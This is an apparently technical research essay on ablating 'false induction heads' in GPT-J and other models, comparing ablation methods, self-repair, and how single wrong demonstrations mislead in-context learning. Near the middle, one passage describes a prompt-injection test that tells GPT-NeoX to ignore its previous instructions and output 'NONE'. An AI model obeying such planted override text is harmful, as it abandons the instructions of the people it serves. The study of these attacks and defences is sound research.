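The average loss of 1.26 points is smaller than the standard error of GPT-J's average accuracy, which is about 1.5 points. Halawi and colleagues describe the effect as both "negligible" and a small loss. Accuracy fell far more on some datasets. In the comparison with permuted labels, accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by 9.2 points on TweetEval-Atheism, 6.0 on ETHOS and 4.1 on TweetEval-Hate. In the other two comparisons, it fell by 6.2 points on SICK and 4.9 on MedQ-Pairs.

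These losses don't show in the average because accuracy rose elsewhere. With correct demonstrations, it rose by 1.7 points on Poem Sentiment, 1.9 on RTE, and, on SST-2, 3.6 in the comparison with half-correct labels and 4.7 in the comparison with random labels. These gains are consistent with Halawi and colleagues' report that stopping a model at its critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when every label was correct. The late layers therefore seem to do some harm on clean prompts as well.

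Removing five random heads also lowered accuracy, so the choice of heads explains only part of the losses. Random removal lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on ETHOS, half as much as removing the selected heads, and by 1.5 points on TweetEval-Hate. On TweetEval-Atheism, it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the selected heads, so the choice of heads explains most of the loss there.

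The change in accuracy on prompts with correct demonstrations was measured three times, once for each kind of wrong label they were compared with. The kind of prompt and the removed heads were the same each time, so the three values should differ only by chance. For TweetEval-Atheism they are -9.2, -7.0 and -3.6, presumably because each comparison drew its own prompts. All three are clearly negative, so removing the heads almost certainly lowers accuracy on this dataset, but the drop could be 4 points or 9. The standard errors in the appendix don't help to narrow this down. The one for the gain on RTE is 0.02, which can't be right if the unit is percentage points, because it is only a fifth of the change that a single prompt can make.

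If the averages of -1.26, -2.36 and -1.58 are treated as three estimates of one quantity, removing the heads lowers accuracy with correct demonstrations by about 1.7 points. A user with a mixture of tasks might accept that loss, but one whose only task resembles TweetEval-Atheism would see a different change, which the prefix-matching score does not predict.

The tasks that lost the most accuracy have no obvious common feature. ETHOS and TweetEval-Atheism both use answers such as "yes" and "no", which don't describe the text, while the sentiment tasks, whose accuracy held steady or improved, use words like "positive". The model may depend more on its demonstrations when the labels don't indicate what the task is, but RTE improved even though its labels, "True" and "False", are also uninformative.

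### When the gap shrinks for the wrong reason

Gap reduction can come from higher accuracy with wrong demonstrations, which is the intended benefit, or from lower accuracy with correct ones, as with GPT-NeoX's late MLPs. If accuracy with correct demonstrations falls from 70% to 60% while accuracy with wrong ones stays at 50%, the gap halves, although the model gets no more of the misleading prompts right. A model damaged so badly that it guesses will score the same on both kinds of prompt, which counts as a 100% gap reduction. The measure can also fail to reflect a real improvement, because if accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with correct demonstrations and from 50% to 60% with wrong ones, the gap reduction is zero.

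To separate the two changes, let $C$ and $I$ be accuracy with correct and incorrect demonstrations before the ablation, $C'$ and $I'$ the same quantities after it, $G = C - I$ the original gap, and $r$ the gap reduction as a fraction. The new gap is $(1-r)G$, so

$$I' - I = rG + (C' - C) .$$

The left-hand side is the gain for a user with a misleading prompt. If accuracy with correct demonstrations falls, this gain is positive only when $rG$ is larger than the fall.

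In three cases, removing the five heads made GPT-J less accurate with both correct and misleading demonstrations. On TweetEval-Atheism, accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by 7.0 points, and the gap between that accuracy and accuracy with half-correct labels widened, so accuracy with half-correct labels must have fallen by more than 7.0 points. By the same reasoning, accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points on ETHOS with random labels and by more than 1.7 on MedQ-Pairs.

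ETHOS with permuted labels is a less visible case, because the gap shrank by 20.9% but accuracy with permuted labels probably fell. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by 6.0 points, so accuracy with permuted labels rose only if the original gap was wider than $6.0/0.209 = 28.7$ points. Accuracies on a two-class task move in steps of 0.1 points, so both the gap and the part of it that disappears must be multiples of 0.1. Removing the selected heads closed 20.90% of the gap and removing random heads closed 5.97%, which match the fractions 14/67 and 4/67. The gap was therefore 6.7 points, of which 1.4 and 0.4 disappeared, or some multiple of 6.7. If it was 6.7 points, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy with permuted labels by 4.6 points. If it was twice that, accuracy still fell by 3.2 points. Accuracy would have risen only if the gap was 33.5 points or more, which is wider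 than GPT-J's average gap of 28.

On RTE, by contrast, the gap shrank and accuracy with correct demonstrations rose, so accuracy with permuted labels must have risen by more than the gap shrank. The gap shrank by 59/62 of its original size, leaving 3/62. If it was 6.2 points, 0.3 points remained, and accuracy with permuted labels rose by 7.8 points.

### Large percentages of small gaps

Dividing by the gap causes a second problem, because a few of the gaps were tiny. The most striking figure in the appendix is the 115.79% reduction on MRPC with random labels. It equals 22/19, and the 47.37% for random heads equals 9/19, so the gap was most likely 1.9 points. Removing the selected heads changed it by 2.2 points, and removing random heads changed it by 0.9. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a single accuracy and about 2 for the difference between two. The true gap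 might therefore have been zero, so a percentage of it has no useful meaning.

The average for the random-head control is distorted even more. With half-correct labels, removing the selected heads narrowed the gap by an average of 15.14% over 14 datasets, while removing random heads widened it by 16.50%, a difference of more than 30 percentage points. Nearly all of the 16.50% comes from RTE, where removing random heads widened the gap by 218.18%. That is 24/11, or a gap of 1.1 points that grew by 2.4. RTE alone adds 15.6 percentage points to the average. Without it, the averages would be a 13.5% reduction for the selected heads and a 1.0% increase for the random ones, cutting the difference between them by about half.

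This problem affects permuted labels less because they produce wider gaps. With permuted labels, removing random heads as a control changed the gap by less than 12% in either direction on ten of the eleven datasets in the table above.

Averaging percentages also gives a narrow gap as much influence as a wide one. If one dataset has a gap of 2 points that closes completely and another has a gap of 50 points that closes by a fifth, the mean reduction is 60%, although only 12 of the 52 points, or 23%, have disappeared. Averaging the reductions in accuracy points avoids this problem.

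### GPT-J's averages in points

Halawi and colleagues report the ablation's effects only as changes and percentages, so the resulting accuracies have to be calculated. Before the ablation, GPT-J averaged 65.54% with correct demonstrations and 37.42% with permuted ones, a gap of 28.12 points. The ablation reduced accuracy with correct demonstrations by 1.26 points, to $65.54 - 1.26 = 64.28$%, and narrowed the gap by 38.98%, to 17.16 points. Accuracy with permuted demonstrations therefore rose to $64.28 - 17.16 = 47.12$%.

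| GPT-J | Correct demonstrations | Permuted labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5 | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| Five heads removed (illustrative) | 64.3 | 47.1 | 17.2 |
| All heads after layer 16 removed | 64.5 | 47.6 | 16.9 |

The middle row is illustrative because it applies an average of percentages to an average gap, and the two-dataset example shows how far the result can be from the true figure. RTE and MRPC had the largest reductions and probably had gaps well below the average, so the true figure for permuted labels may be somewhat lower than 47.1%.

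By this calculation, 9.7 of the 11 points by which the gap closed with permuted labels are a real gain on misleading prompts, and the other 1.3 are a loss on correct ones. The critique of the measure therefore does not overturn the result for permuted labels. With half-correct labels, the gap is only about 12 points, so a 15% reduction is 1.8 points. That is less than the 2.4 points lost with correct demonstrations, so by the same formula, accuracy with half-correct labels fell by about half a point. With random labels and a gap of 15 points, the gain would be about 3 points.

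Random guessing would average 36.8% accuracy across the 14 datasets. Six of them have two labels, five have three, AG News has four, TREC has six and DBPedia has fourteen. GPT-J with permuted labels did no better than guessing on average, although it scored below chance on some datasets by copying the permuted labels and kept some of the right answers on others. Without the five heads, its average was about 10 points above chance and still 17 points below its accuracy with correct demonstrations.

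Removing five heads has close to the same effect as removing all of the nearly 200 heads after layer 16. Either the rest of those late heads contribute little to copying, or some of them copy and others correct for it, so the effects of removing them cancel out. It is not possible to tell which from this comparison, because some of the five heads may be in layers 14 to 16, which were still intact when the late heads were removed.

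### The missing baseline

When the labels are permuted, a user could delete the demonstrations instead of removing heads, so whether 47.1% is a good result depends on how well the model does without demonstrations. If GPT-J scored 55% on the bare questions, deleting the demonstrations would work better than removing the heads. If it scored 42%, the altered model would have gained something useful from the demonstrations even though all their labels are wrong, perhaps the format of the task or the kind of text to expect. Halawi and colleagues measured the full model without demonstrations when they studied its layers, but their ablation results cover only prompts with demonstrations.

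Running the altered model on the bare questions would also show whether the five heads do anything besides copying from demonstrations.

Calibrated accuracy could also stay the same if the altered model started to answer "True" to nearly everything, even though a user would see many more errors. Plain accuracy before and after the ablation would show this.

The random-head control needs more draws. Halawi and colleagues compared ablating the selected heads with ablating just one set of five random heads, although they used 100 random sets to check which labels the heads promote. On MRPC with permuted labels, the random heads closed 23% of the gap, and one draw is not enough to tell whether that is common. With 100 sets, one could rank the selected heads against a distribution for each dataset. Drawing the random heads only from the late layers would also make the baseline stricter.

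### More than five heads

Five is a convenient number, and removing a different number of heads might better balance the benefit against the harm on clean prompts. Halawi and colleagues also removed the 15, 35 and 75 highest-scoring heads (75 is 17% of the model's heads), and report that the improvement on Unnatural grew as they removed more.

This result makes it unlikely that the five heads are the whole mechanism, at least on Unnatural, but the experiment is of limited use for deciding how many heads to remove. The heads were scored on Unnatural, so removing high scorers should work best there. Its questions are also very easy. Deciding that a beet is a vegetable probably depends little on the upper layers, whereas judging whether one sentence follows from another may depend on them a good deal. On the 14 real datasets, removing nearly 200 late heads helped hardly more than removing five.

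Plotting accuracy on those datasets against the number of heads removed, with correct, permuted and absent demonstrations, would show where the benefit levels off and where the loss of accuracy on clean prompts starts to grow. These points may well differ by task. On SST-2, where accuracy rose even with correct demonstrations, there may be room to remove more heads, while on TweetEval-Atheism five may already be too many.

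Removing five heads leaves about 60% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues say they may have missed some of the components that carry false labels, or zeroing the heads may itself do damage, as zeroing whole layers may. They suggest replacing each head's output with its average instead. If zeroing does damage, it would also inflate the measured accuracy loss with correct demonstrations, so zero ablation may understate how separable the heads are from the rest of the model.

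### Beyond GPT-J

Halawi and colleagues published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024 and released their code, but no one appears to have repeated the five-head ablation on a newer or larger model. The evidence for its effect on accuracy comes from one model from 2021.

Halawi and colleagues computed prefix-matching scores for three models but report the effect of removing the top five heads only for GPT-J, which was also the most favourable of the three. Removing all the late heads did not help GPT-NeoX, so removing a handful of them would probably not have helped much either.

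The closest work on newer models is the study of shifted sums by Ye and colleagues, who relate their findings to false induction heads. In their view, the model in both settings first works out the ordinary answer and then infers from the demonstrations what to do with it. For the beet prompt, this would mean recognising a vegetable and then applying the rule that vegetables are called "sport". They also found two other groups of heads that help handle false demonstrations, which they call consolidation heads and previous-token heads. If similar groups exist in GPT-J, a score based on attention to labels would have missed them, and they could account for part of the remaining 60%.

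Replacing the outputs of six heads in Gemma-2 9B had a far stronger effect than anything in GPT-J, but the replacements came from a run with ordinary sums, so the model received the right information as well as losing the wrong information. Liu zeroed heads in Pythia-1B on prompts whose labels were all the same, and this did not help. Neither experiment is a replication, and their results disagree.

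The finding is also limited to text classification with many demonstrations, the task in all 14 datasets. For most of these datasets, GPT-J can use the ordinary meanings of the label words. If the labels were arbitrary, removing the heads could lower accuracy with correct demonstrations by much more than a point or two.

Halawi and colleagues also did not test the five heads on other kinds of misleading text. They did a preliminary analysis of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads, by adding a line that told GPT-NeoX to ignore its previous instructions and output "NONE". Stopping the model at layer 20 gave better accuracy than running all of it, as it had with false labels. But stopping early discards whole layers, so the result doesn't show whether a small set of heads was responsible.

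## Ways of disabling a head, and how the rest of the model compensates

Removing five heads from GPT-J closed about two fifths of the accuracy gap between prompts with permuted labels and prompts with correct ones, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by about a point. Both figures depend on how the heads were removed. Halawi and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, but researchers can also replace them with other values, and later layers respond differently to each replacement.

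### What each method leaves in the residual stream

A head adds a vector $o = \mu + \delta$ to the residual stream, where $\mu$ is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts and $\delta$ is the deviation from that average on the current prompt.

- Zero ablation replaces $o$ with zeros, so the stream loses both $\mu$ and $\delta$.
- Mean ablation replaces $o$ with $\mu$, so the stream loses only $\delta$.
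- Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another prompt, which swaps $\delta$ for a different $\delta'$.
- Scaling multiplies $o$ by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks both parts.
- Uniform attention leaves the head's matrices alone but gives each of the $i$ positions it can read the same weight, $1/i$.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the second favours "sport" when positive and "plant/vegetable" when negative. A copying head writes (4, 1) when the demonstrations point to "sport" and (4, -1) when they point to "plant/vegetable". Both happen equally often, so its average output is (4, 0). The rest of the model contributes (1, -0.5), which favours "plant/vegetable", the true answer for a beet. The false labels in the beet prompt point to "sport", so the head writes (4, 1), the sum is (5, 0.5), and the model answers "sport".

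| Method | Head's output | Stream afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | (5, 0.5) | sport |
| Zero | (0, 0) | (1, -0.5) | plant/vegetable |
| Mean | (4, 0) | (5, -0.5) | plant/vegetable |
| Resample from a correctly labelled prompt | (4, -1) | (5, -1.5) | plant/vegetable |
| Scale to three quarters | (3, 0.75) | (4, 0.25) | sport |
| Scale to half | (2, 0.5) | (3, 0) | tie |

Resampling here removes the wrong evidence, but the replacement also adds evidence for the right answer. If the other prompt had also pointed to "sport", resampling would have changed nothing. A single replacement is therefore a noisy measurement. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

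Uniform attention does not fit in the table because its result depends on every token in the prompt. If a head puts a weight of 0.4 on each of two "sport" labels in a 40-token prompt, flattening its attention reduces their combined weight from 0.8 to 0.05. The head still writes a vector, now averaged over the whole prompt.

### Why zero is not a neutral value

During training, the later layers in this example only received streams whose first number, $x_1$, was 5. Suppose one of their neurons computes $\max(0, x_1 - 3)$. Its output is normally 2, and mean ablation leaves it at 2. Zeroing the head lowers $x_1$ to 1, so the neuron outputs 0. The model is now off-distribution, meaning that its internal state is unlike those that occurred in training.

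Zero ablation can inflate the measured cost on clean prompts. With correct demonstrations, the head writes (4, -1) and the stream is (5, -1.5). Zero and mean ablation both weaken the evidence for "plant/vegetable" from -1.5 to -0.5, which is the real loss from removing what the head copied. Zeroing also removes the constant that keeps the neuron active. If the neuron helps with the task, accuracy falls further, even though the constant carried no information about the labels.

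The same damage would lower accuracy on misleading prompts, and may partly explain why Halawi and colleagues' ablation did not close the whole gap. On their measure, a head's average output matters mostly because it affects later layers and normalisation. If a head always raised the score for "sport" by the same amount, removing it would lower that score equally for every test input, and calibration would largely cancel the change.

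Zeroing can also make an ablation look better than it is. Before computing the logits, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. When the stream is scaled to length one, its second number is -0.45 after zeroing but only -0.10 after mean ablation. Zeroing removes a large constant from the stream, so the remaining evidence has more effect on the logits.

Setting a component to zero can also add evidence for one of the answers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe an ablation by where the new value falls relative to the component's values on two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false one. If a neuron's value is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. The false statement's value is one unit below the midpoint, and zero is four units below it. Zeroing this neuron to erase its evidence therefore gives the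 rest of the model a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does.

Mean ablation avoids the most extreme values, but the average (4, 0) is a vector that the copying head never writes. The average also depends on the reference prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete what varies between prompts and preserve what is constant. If all the reference prompts sort objects into the same three categories, the average may still give later layers the information that one of those three labels should come next, while an average over ordinary text probably would not.

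*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the head's output with the constant that minimises the model's loss on the task. By definition, neither zero nor the average can give a lower loss on the prompts used to find that constant, so the remaining loss is a better estimate of how much performance suffers when the head's output stops varying with the prompt.

### How often the methods disagree

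In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zeroing heads and mean ablation gave different results. The aim was to find the head in layer 12 that drives a feature (a pattern of internal activity) marking the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one head reduced the feature's activity by 57%, while zeroing the head that mattered most for accuracy on the copying task reduced it by only 12%. Mean ablation of the first head instead raised the feature's activity by 7%, and under this method no head in the layer seemed to drive the feature. Because the experiment covered only one layer of one small model, it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

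In other work, zero and mean ablation give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. The score fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between test samples. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. The choice of method probably matters little when removing a set of heads has an effect this large. But the reported losses on clean prompts in GPT-J average only a point or two, so an artefact of a few points from the ablation method could account for all of them.

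Zeroing components tends to make more of them look necessary than replacing their outputs with averages (mean ablation). *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut models down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more parts when it zeroed the rest than when it used mean ablation. But mean ablation often failed to distinguish clearly between groups of heads in preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studied heads in reasoning models. The paper therefore relied on zeroing, but treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

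Two researchers who both zero a head may remove different things, depending on where they zero it. In most software, the outputs of all heads in a layer sit side by side until a shared matrix mixes them. Zeroing a head's slice before the mixing removes that head, while zeroing a slice of the same size afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two methods on a copying task and found that their effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), with no head in common among the top five. Noise does not explain the mismatch, because the correct method, zeroing before the mixing, gave a rank correlation of 0.974 between two halves of the data.

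Scaling a head to half strength might make it mislead less while still helping on clean prompts. But scaling corrects an answer only if the right label overtakes the wrong one, which depends on how large the wrong label's lead was. In the invented example, scaling the head to three quarters halves the lead of "sport" but doesn't change the answer.

### Self-repair

A second complication is that later components may change their output after a head is disabled, partly making up for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

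McGrath and colleagues studied this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

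Whole layers are a drastic thing to remove, but the same happens with single heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared two quantities. The direct effect $\text{DE}$ of a head is what its own output adds to the right token's logit, and $\Delta\text{logit}$ is how far that logit actually moves when they resample the head. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} .$$

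If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers. It was rarely complete, and for the same head it varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average loss of one point can therefore include prompts on which the loss is much larger.

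Part of self-repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all remaining logits grow. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisors before and after the ablation. If the head writes nothing afterwards, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE} .$$

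With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change in scale offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank on 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zeroing.

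Self-repair through normalisation matters less for the choice between two labels, because it scales both labels' logits by the same factor and so can hardly reverse their order. Changes in other heads and MLPs can affect the two logits differently and reverse which label is ahead.

### Backups and counterweights

The best-known example of other heads taking over involves copying. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small completes the sentence with "Mary", largely because three heads called name movers copy that name into the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Mary" normally leads "John" by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three name movers reduces the lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for them. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict.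 Removing a head while its backups remain can therefore understate both what the head did and how much damage its loss does once the backups are gone too.

To find such substitutes, Gong and colleagues measured how much each remaining head mattered before and after they removed the original heads, then ranked the remaining heads by the increase. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the compensation is specific to the heads removed.

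Part of the compensation occurs because later components stop counteracting the removed head, rather than because a backup component switches on. Suppose a head raises the score for "sport" by 1 and a later component responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the reason for that response, so the score falls by only 0.3 overall. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed to two heads that suppress copied tokens in this way.

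Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally comes from later components that already oppose a signal before it is removed, rather than from components that activate in response to its loss. They varied a component's signal in steps between its values on a true and a false statement, and recorded how later components responded. If a later component activated only in response to a loss, its output would stay flat up to some threshold. If it always opposed the signal, its output would change in proportion to the signal. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later components they examined changed in proportion, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads changed in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence for judging simple statements and for the name task, but weaker evidence for a general claim, because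 Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components for their influence on words meaning "true" or "false".

Either mechanism could hide part of the benefit of removing a false induction head. A backup could copy the false label instead, or a component that had been suppressing the label could suppress it less. Whether this happens is uncertain, because Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

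### Reading a reported trade-off

For GPT-J, the ablations of whole layers give some indication of whether other heads compensate for the loss of the five. If other heads after layer 16 did so, removing all the late heads should lower accuracy further with correct demonstrations and raise it further with permuted ones. Both accuracies were within a point of the estimates for removing the five heads alone, and removing the late MLPs as well made little difference. The small average loss of accuracy with correct demonstrations therefore probably does not depend on late components compensating, although zeroing so much of the network may have side effects that mask the change.

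Whether to count an artefact as a drawback of removing heads depends on the purpose. For someone who plans to run GPT-J with five heads zeroed, the measured accuracy is the right figure, because it includes every loss that zeroing causes and any gain from self-repair. Testing whether harmful copying can be separated from useful copying instead requires measuring only the loss that comes from missing information.

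Disabling the same five heads could lower accuracy a lot under zeroing, if later layers rely on their average output, but only a little under mean ablation, if that average preserves the list of possible labels. Resampling their outputs from prompts with correct labels could even raise accuracy. A one-point loss under mean ablation in one model is therefore not comparable with a three-point loss under zeroing in another.

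Zeroing random heads is only a partial control, because their average outputs may be smaller than those of the selected heads, so zeroing them would disturb the model less. A stricter control would use random heads whose average outputs are as large as those of the selected heads. Repeating the test with mean ablation would be especially informative on TweetEval-Atheism, where zeroing the five heads lowered the score by up to 9 points with correct demonstrations. If most of the loss remains, the model probably needs what these heads copy.

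## One wrong example among many right ones

The prompts that misled GPT-J had wrong labels on about half of their demonstrations or more, and GPT-J already knew roughly what the labels meant for many of the tasks. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu instead corrupted a single demonstration in each prompt and chose tasks that a model can learn only from its prompt.

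Wrong labels matter less when a model can do the task without examples. On ordinary classification and multiple-choice tasks, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that accuracy hardly depended on how many labels were correct, and that demonstrations with only wrong labels still worked better than no demonstrations. GPT-J was a partial exception, losing nearly 10% on classification when every label was wrong. A model can ignore a bad label on a film review if it can already recognize positive reviews, but it has to rely on the examples when it must infer an unknown rule.

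### Two tasks that need examples

In the first task, Operator Induction, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which. This is a shortened version of a corrupted prompt:

```
Work out which operation ? stands for, then answer the last line.
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

Three lines follow addition and one follows subtraction. The right answer is 9, and a model that adopts the corrupted rule answers 3.

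In the other task, Fake Word Inference, the demonstrations translate invented phrases into a colour and an object. If "zandolex" means "purple" in three lines and "blue" in one, the model should answer "purple" when asked for the colour of a new "zandolex" object. The model only needs to copy this answer from the prompt, whereas in Operator Induction it has to infer the operation and then calculate.

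Jiao and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asking them to reason step by step before answering. Without demonstrations, the models got 3 to 8% of the Fake Word questions right and 32 to 42% of the Operator Induction questions, close to the third expected from guessing among three operations. Four correct demonstrations raised accuracy on both tasks to between 82 and 99%.

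The design treats all demonstrations as equally strong evidence, though they aren't quite equal. For example, "2 ? 2 = 4" fits both addition and multiplication. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) argues more generally that an example's usefulness depends on the other examples and on the query. These differences should largely average out over the 720 comparisons that Jiao and colleagues made with four demonstrations. They used 60 queries, corrupted each of the four positions in turn, and repeated this three times.

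### How much damage one example does

One corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by up to 58 points in Operator Induction. Jiao and colleagues still found a loss with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct. *MIR-Bench* reported only a slight loss when fewer than one in eight of its 64 examples were wrong. The two results are compatible because the tasks and models differ, but even a small share of errors can lower accuracy.

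When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operation in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Both rates are above the 50% maximum expected if the models picked one of the two wrong operations at random.

The damage also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position. Liu found an extreme position effect in the reverse case, where seven labels were wrong and one was right. The correct demonstration raised accuracy from zero to 100% when it came just before the query, but had no effect when it came first. Liu therefore suggests ending a prompt with a correctly labelled example that differs from the rest. This defence requires one example known to be right, but no changes to the model.

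Gao and Gao traced part of this preference for recent examples to individual heads in Qwen3-4B. The upper-layer heads that retrieve labels favour recent ones, while 24 other heads, which they call brakes, push against the label the model saw last. With correct demonstrations, removing the brakes raised the model's margin for the right label by 1.39 nats (one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7), nearly tripling it. But the model then tended to prefer whichever label came last. So although the ablation appears to help on clean prompts, it would probably make the model easier to mislead with a corrupted final demonstration.

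Position may affect larger models differently. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations around the prompt, and models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters did best with the block near the beginning. On GSM8K, Llama3 70B did better with the block at the end, where its score rose from 21.5% to 88%. Moving a whole block is not the same as moving one bad example, but the result suggests that position effects in small models may not carry over to large ones.

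### Vulnerability heads

Since the demonstrations are interchangeable, Jiao and colleagues reasoned that uneven damage must come from components that process positions differently. They looked for heads that attend strongly to one demonstration and whose output changes a lot when that demonstration is corrupted. They measured attention and output change at a single position $F$ at the end of the query, just before the answer.

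If $D_p$ is the set of tokens in demonstration $p$, and $a_{F,t}$ is the attention that the head pays from $F$ to token $t$, the attention score is

$$A^{(p)} = \frac{1}{|D_p|} \sum_{t \in D_p} a_{F,t} .$$

Dividing by the number of tokens prevents a long demonstration from scoring higher merely because of its length. The sensitivity score compares the head's output at $F$ when demonstration $p$ is corrupted with its output when all demonstrations are correct:

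$$S^{(p)} = \frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupt}} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert + \varepsilon} .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the score is averaged over different wrong rules. The vulnerability score is the product $A^{(p)} \times S^{(p)}$. If a head puts an average attention of 0.05 on the tokens of the "7 ? 2 = 5" line, its clean output has length 10, and the corruption moves that output by a distance of 4, then its sensitivity is 0.4 and its vulnerability score is 0.02. An equally sensitive head that puts a fifth as much attention on the line scores 0.004.

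Attention and sensitivity were only weakly correlated across heads, so Jiao and colleagues multiplied them instead of using one alone. Most heads scored near zero. The high-scoring heads in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, were mostly in the early and middle layers, although the appendix puts the boundary as late as layer 30.

Neither factor depends on which version of the demonstration is true. Swapping the correct and corrupted lines would change the sensitivity score only through the division by the clean output's length. Any head that represents which operation a line follows has to change its output when the operation changes, so a head that accurately extracts the operation from the examples may also get a high vulnerability score.

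### Susceptible heads

To find heads that influence the final choice between the rules, Jiao and colleagues measured how much each head's output adds to the logits of the right rule and of the wrong one. A head's susceptibility score is the drop in its preference for the right rule when one demonstration is corrupted:

$$\text{susceptibility} = (r - w)_{\text{clean}} - (r - w)_{\text{corrupt}} ,$$

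where $r$ and $w$ are the head's contributions to the right and the wrong rule's logits. The highest-scoring heads are mostly in the late layers. The measure itself favours late layers to some extent, because it counts only direct effects on the output.

A head with a high susceptibility score can still support the right rule. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a rule's logit for each demonstration that follows the rule. With four additions it favours "plus" by 2. With three additions and one subtraction it favours "plus" by 1, so its susceptibility is 1. The head has responded correctly to the evidence, and removing it would take away support for the right answer. False induction heads, by comparison, raised the wrong label's logit above the right one's on the prompts used to find them. An ablation is needed to determine whether susceptible heads do more harm than good.

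Jiao and colleagues decided against activation patching for this search. Replacing an earlier head's output with its output from a clean run would remove the conflict itself, so that head would appear to have resolved it.

### What removing them achieved

Jiao and colleagues masked the top 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind and repeated Operator Induction with one corrupted demonstration. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the intact model's accuracy on corrupted prompts.

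| Model | Heads removed | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | vulnerability | 1.58 ± 1.57 | 4.91 ± 1.55 | 8.49 ± 1.58 |
| | susceptible | 10.33 ± 1.48 | 8.41 ± 1.18 | 8.21 ± 1.50 |
| | random | -0.85 ± 0.42 | -2.34 ± 0.38 | -4.67 ± 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | vulnerability | 1.94 ± 0.87 | 0.88 ± 0.66 | 1.58 ± 0.90 |
| | susceptible | 1.58 ± 0.90 | 1.94 ± 0.87 | 1.94 ± 0.87 |
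| | random | -0.44 ± 0.20 | -2.07 ± 0.85 | -4.24 ± 1.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | vulnerability | -0.03 ± 1.47 | 11.12 ± 1.34 | 8.21 ± 1.38 |
| | susceptible | 0.93 ± 1.46 | 4.34 ± 1.42 | 1.33 ± 1.50 |
| | random | -0.67 ± 0.39 | -2.15 ± 0.52 | -4.38 ± 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | vulnerability | 3.89 ± 1.39 | 4.63 ± 1.39 | 1.97 ± 1.44 |
| | susceptible | 1.30 ± 1.43 | 2.00 ± 1.41 | 1.38 ± 1.49 |
| | random | -0.93 ± 0.41 | -2.56 ± 0.36 | -4.92 ± 0.53 |

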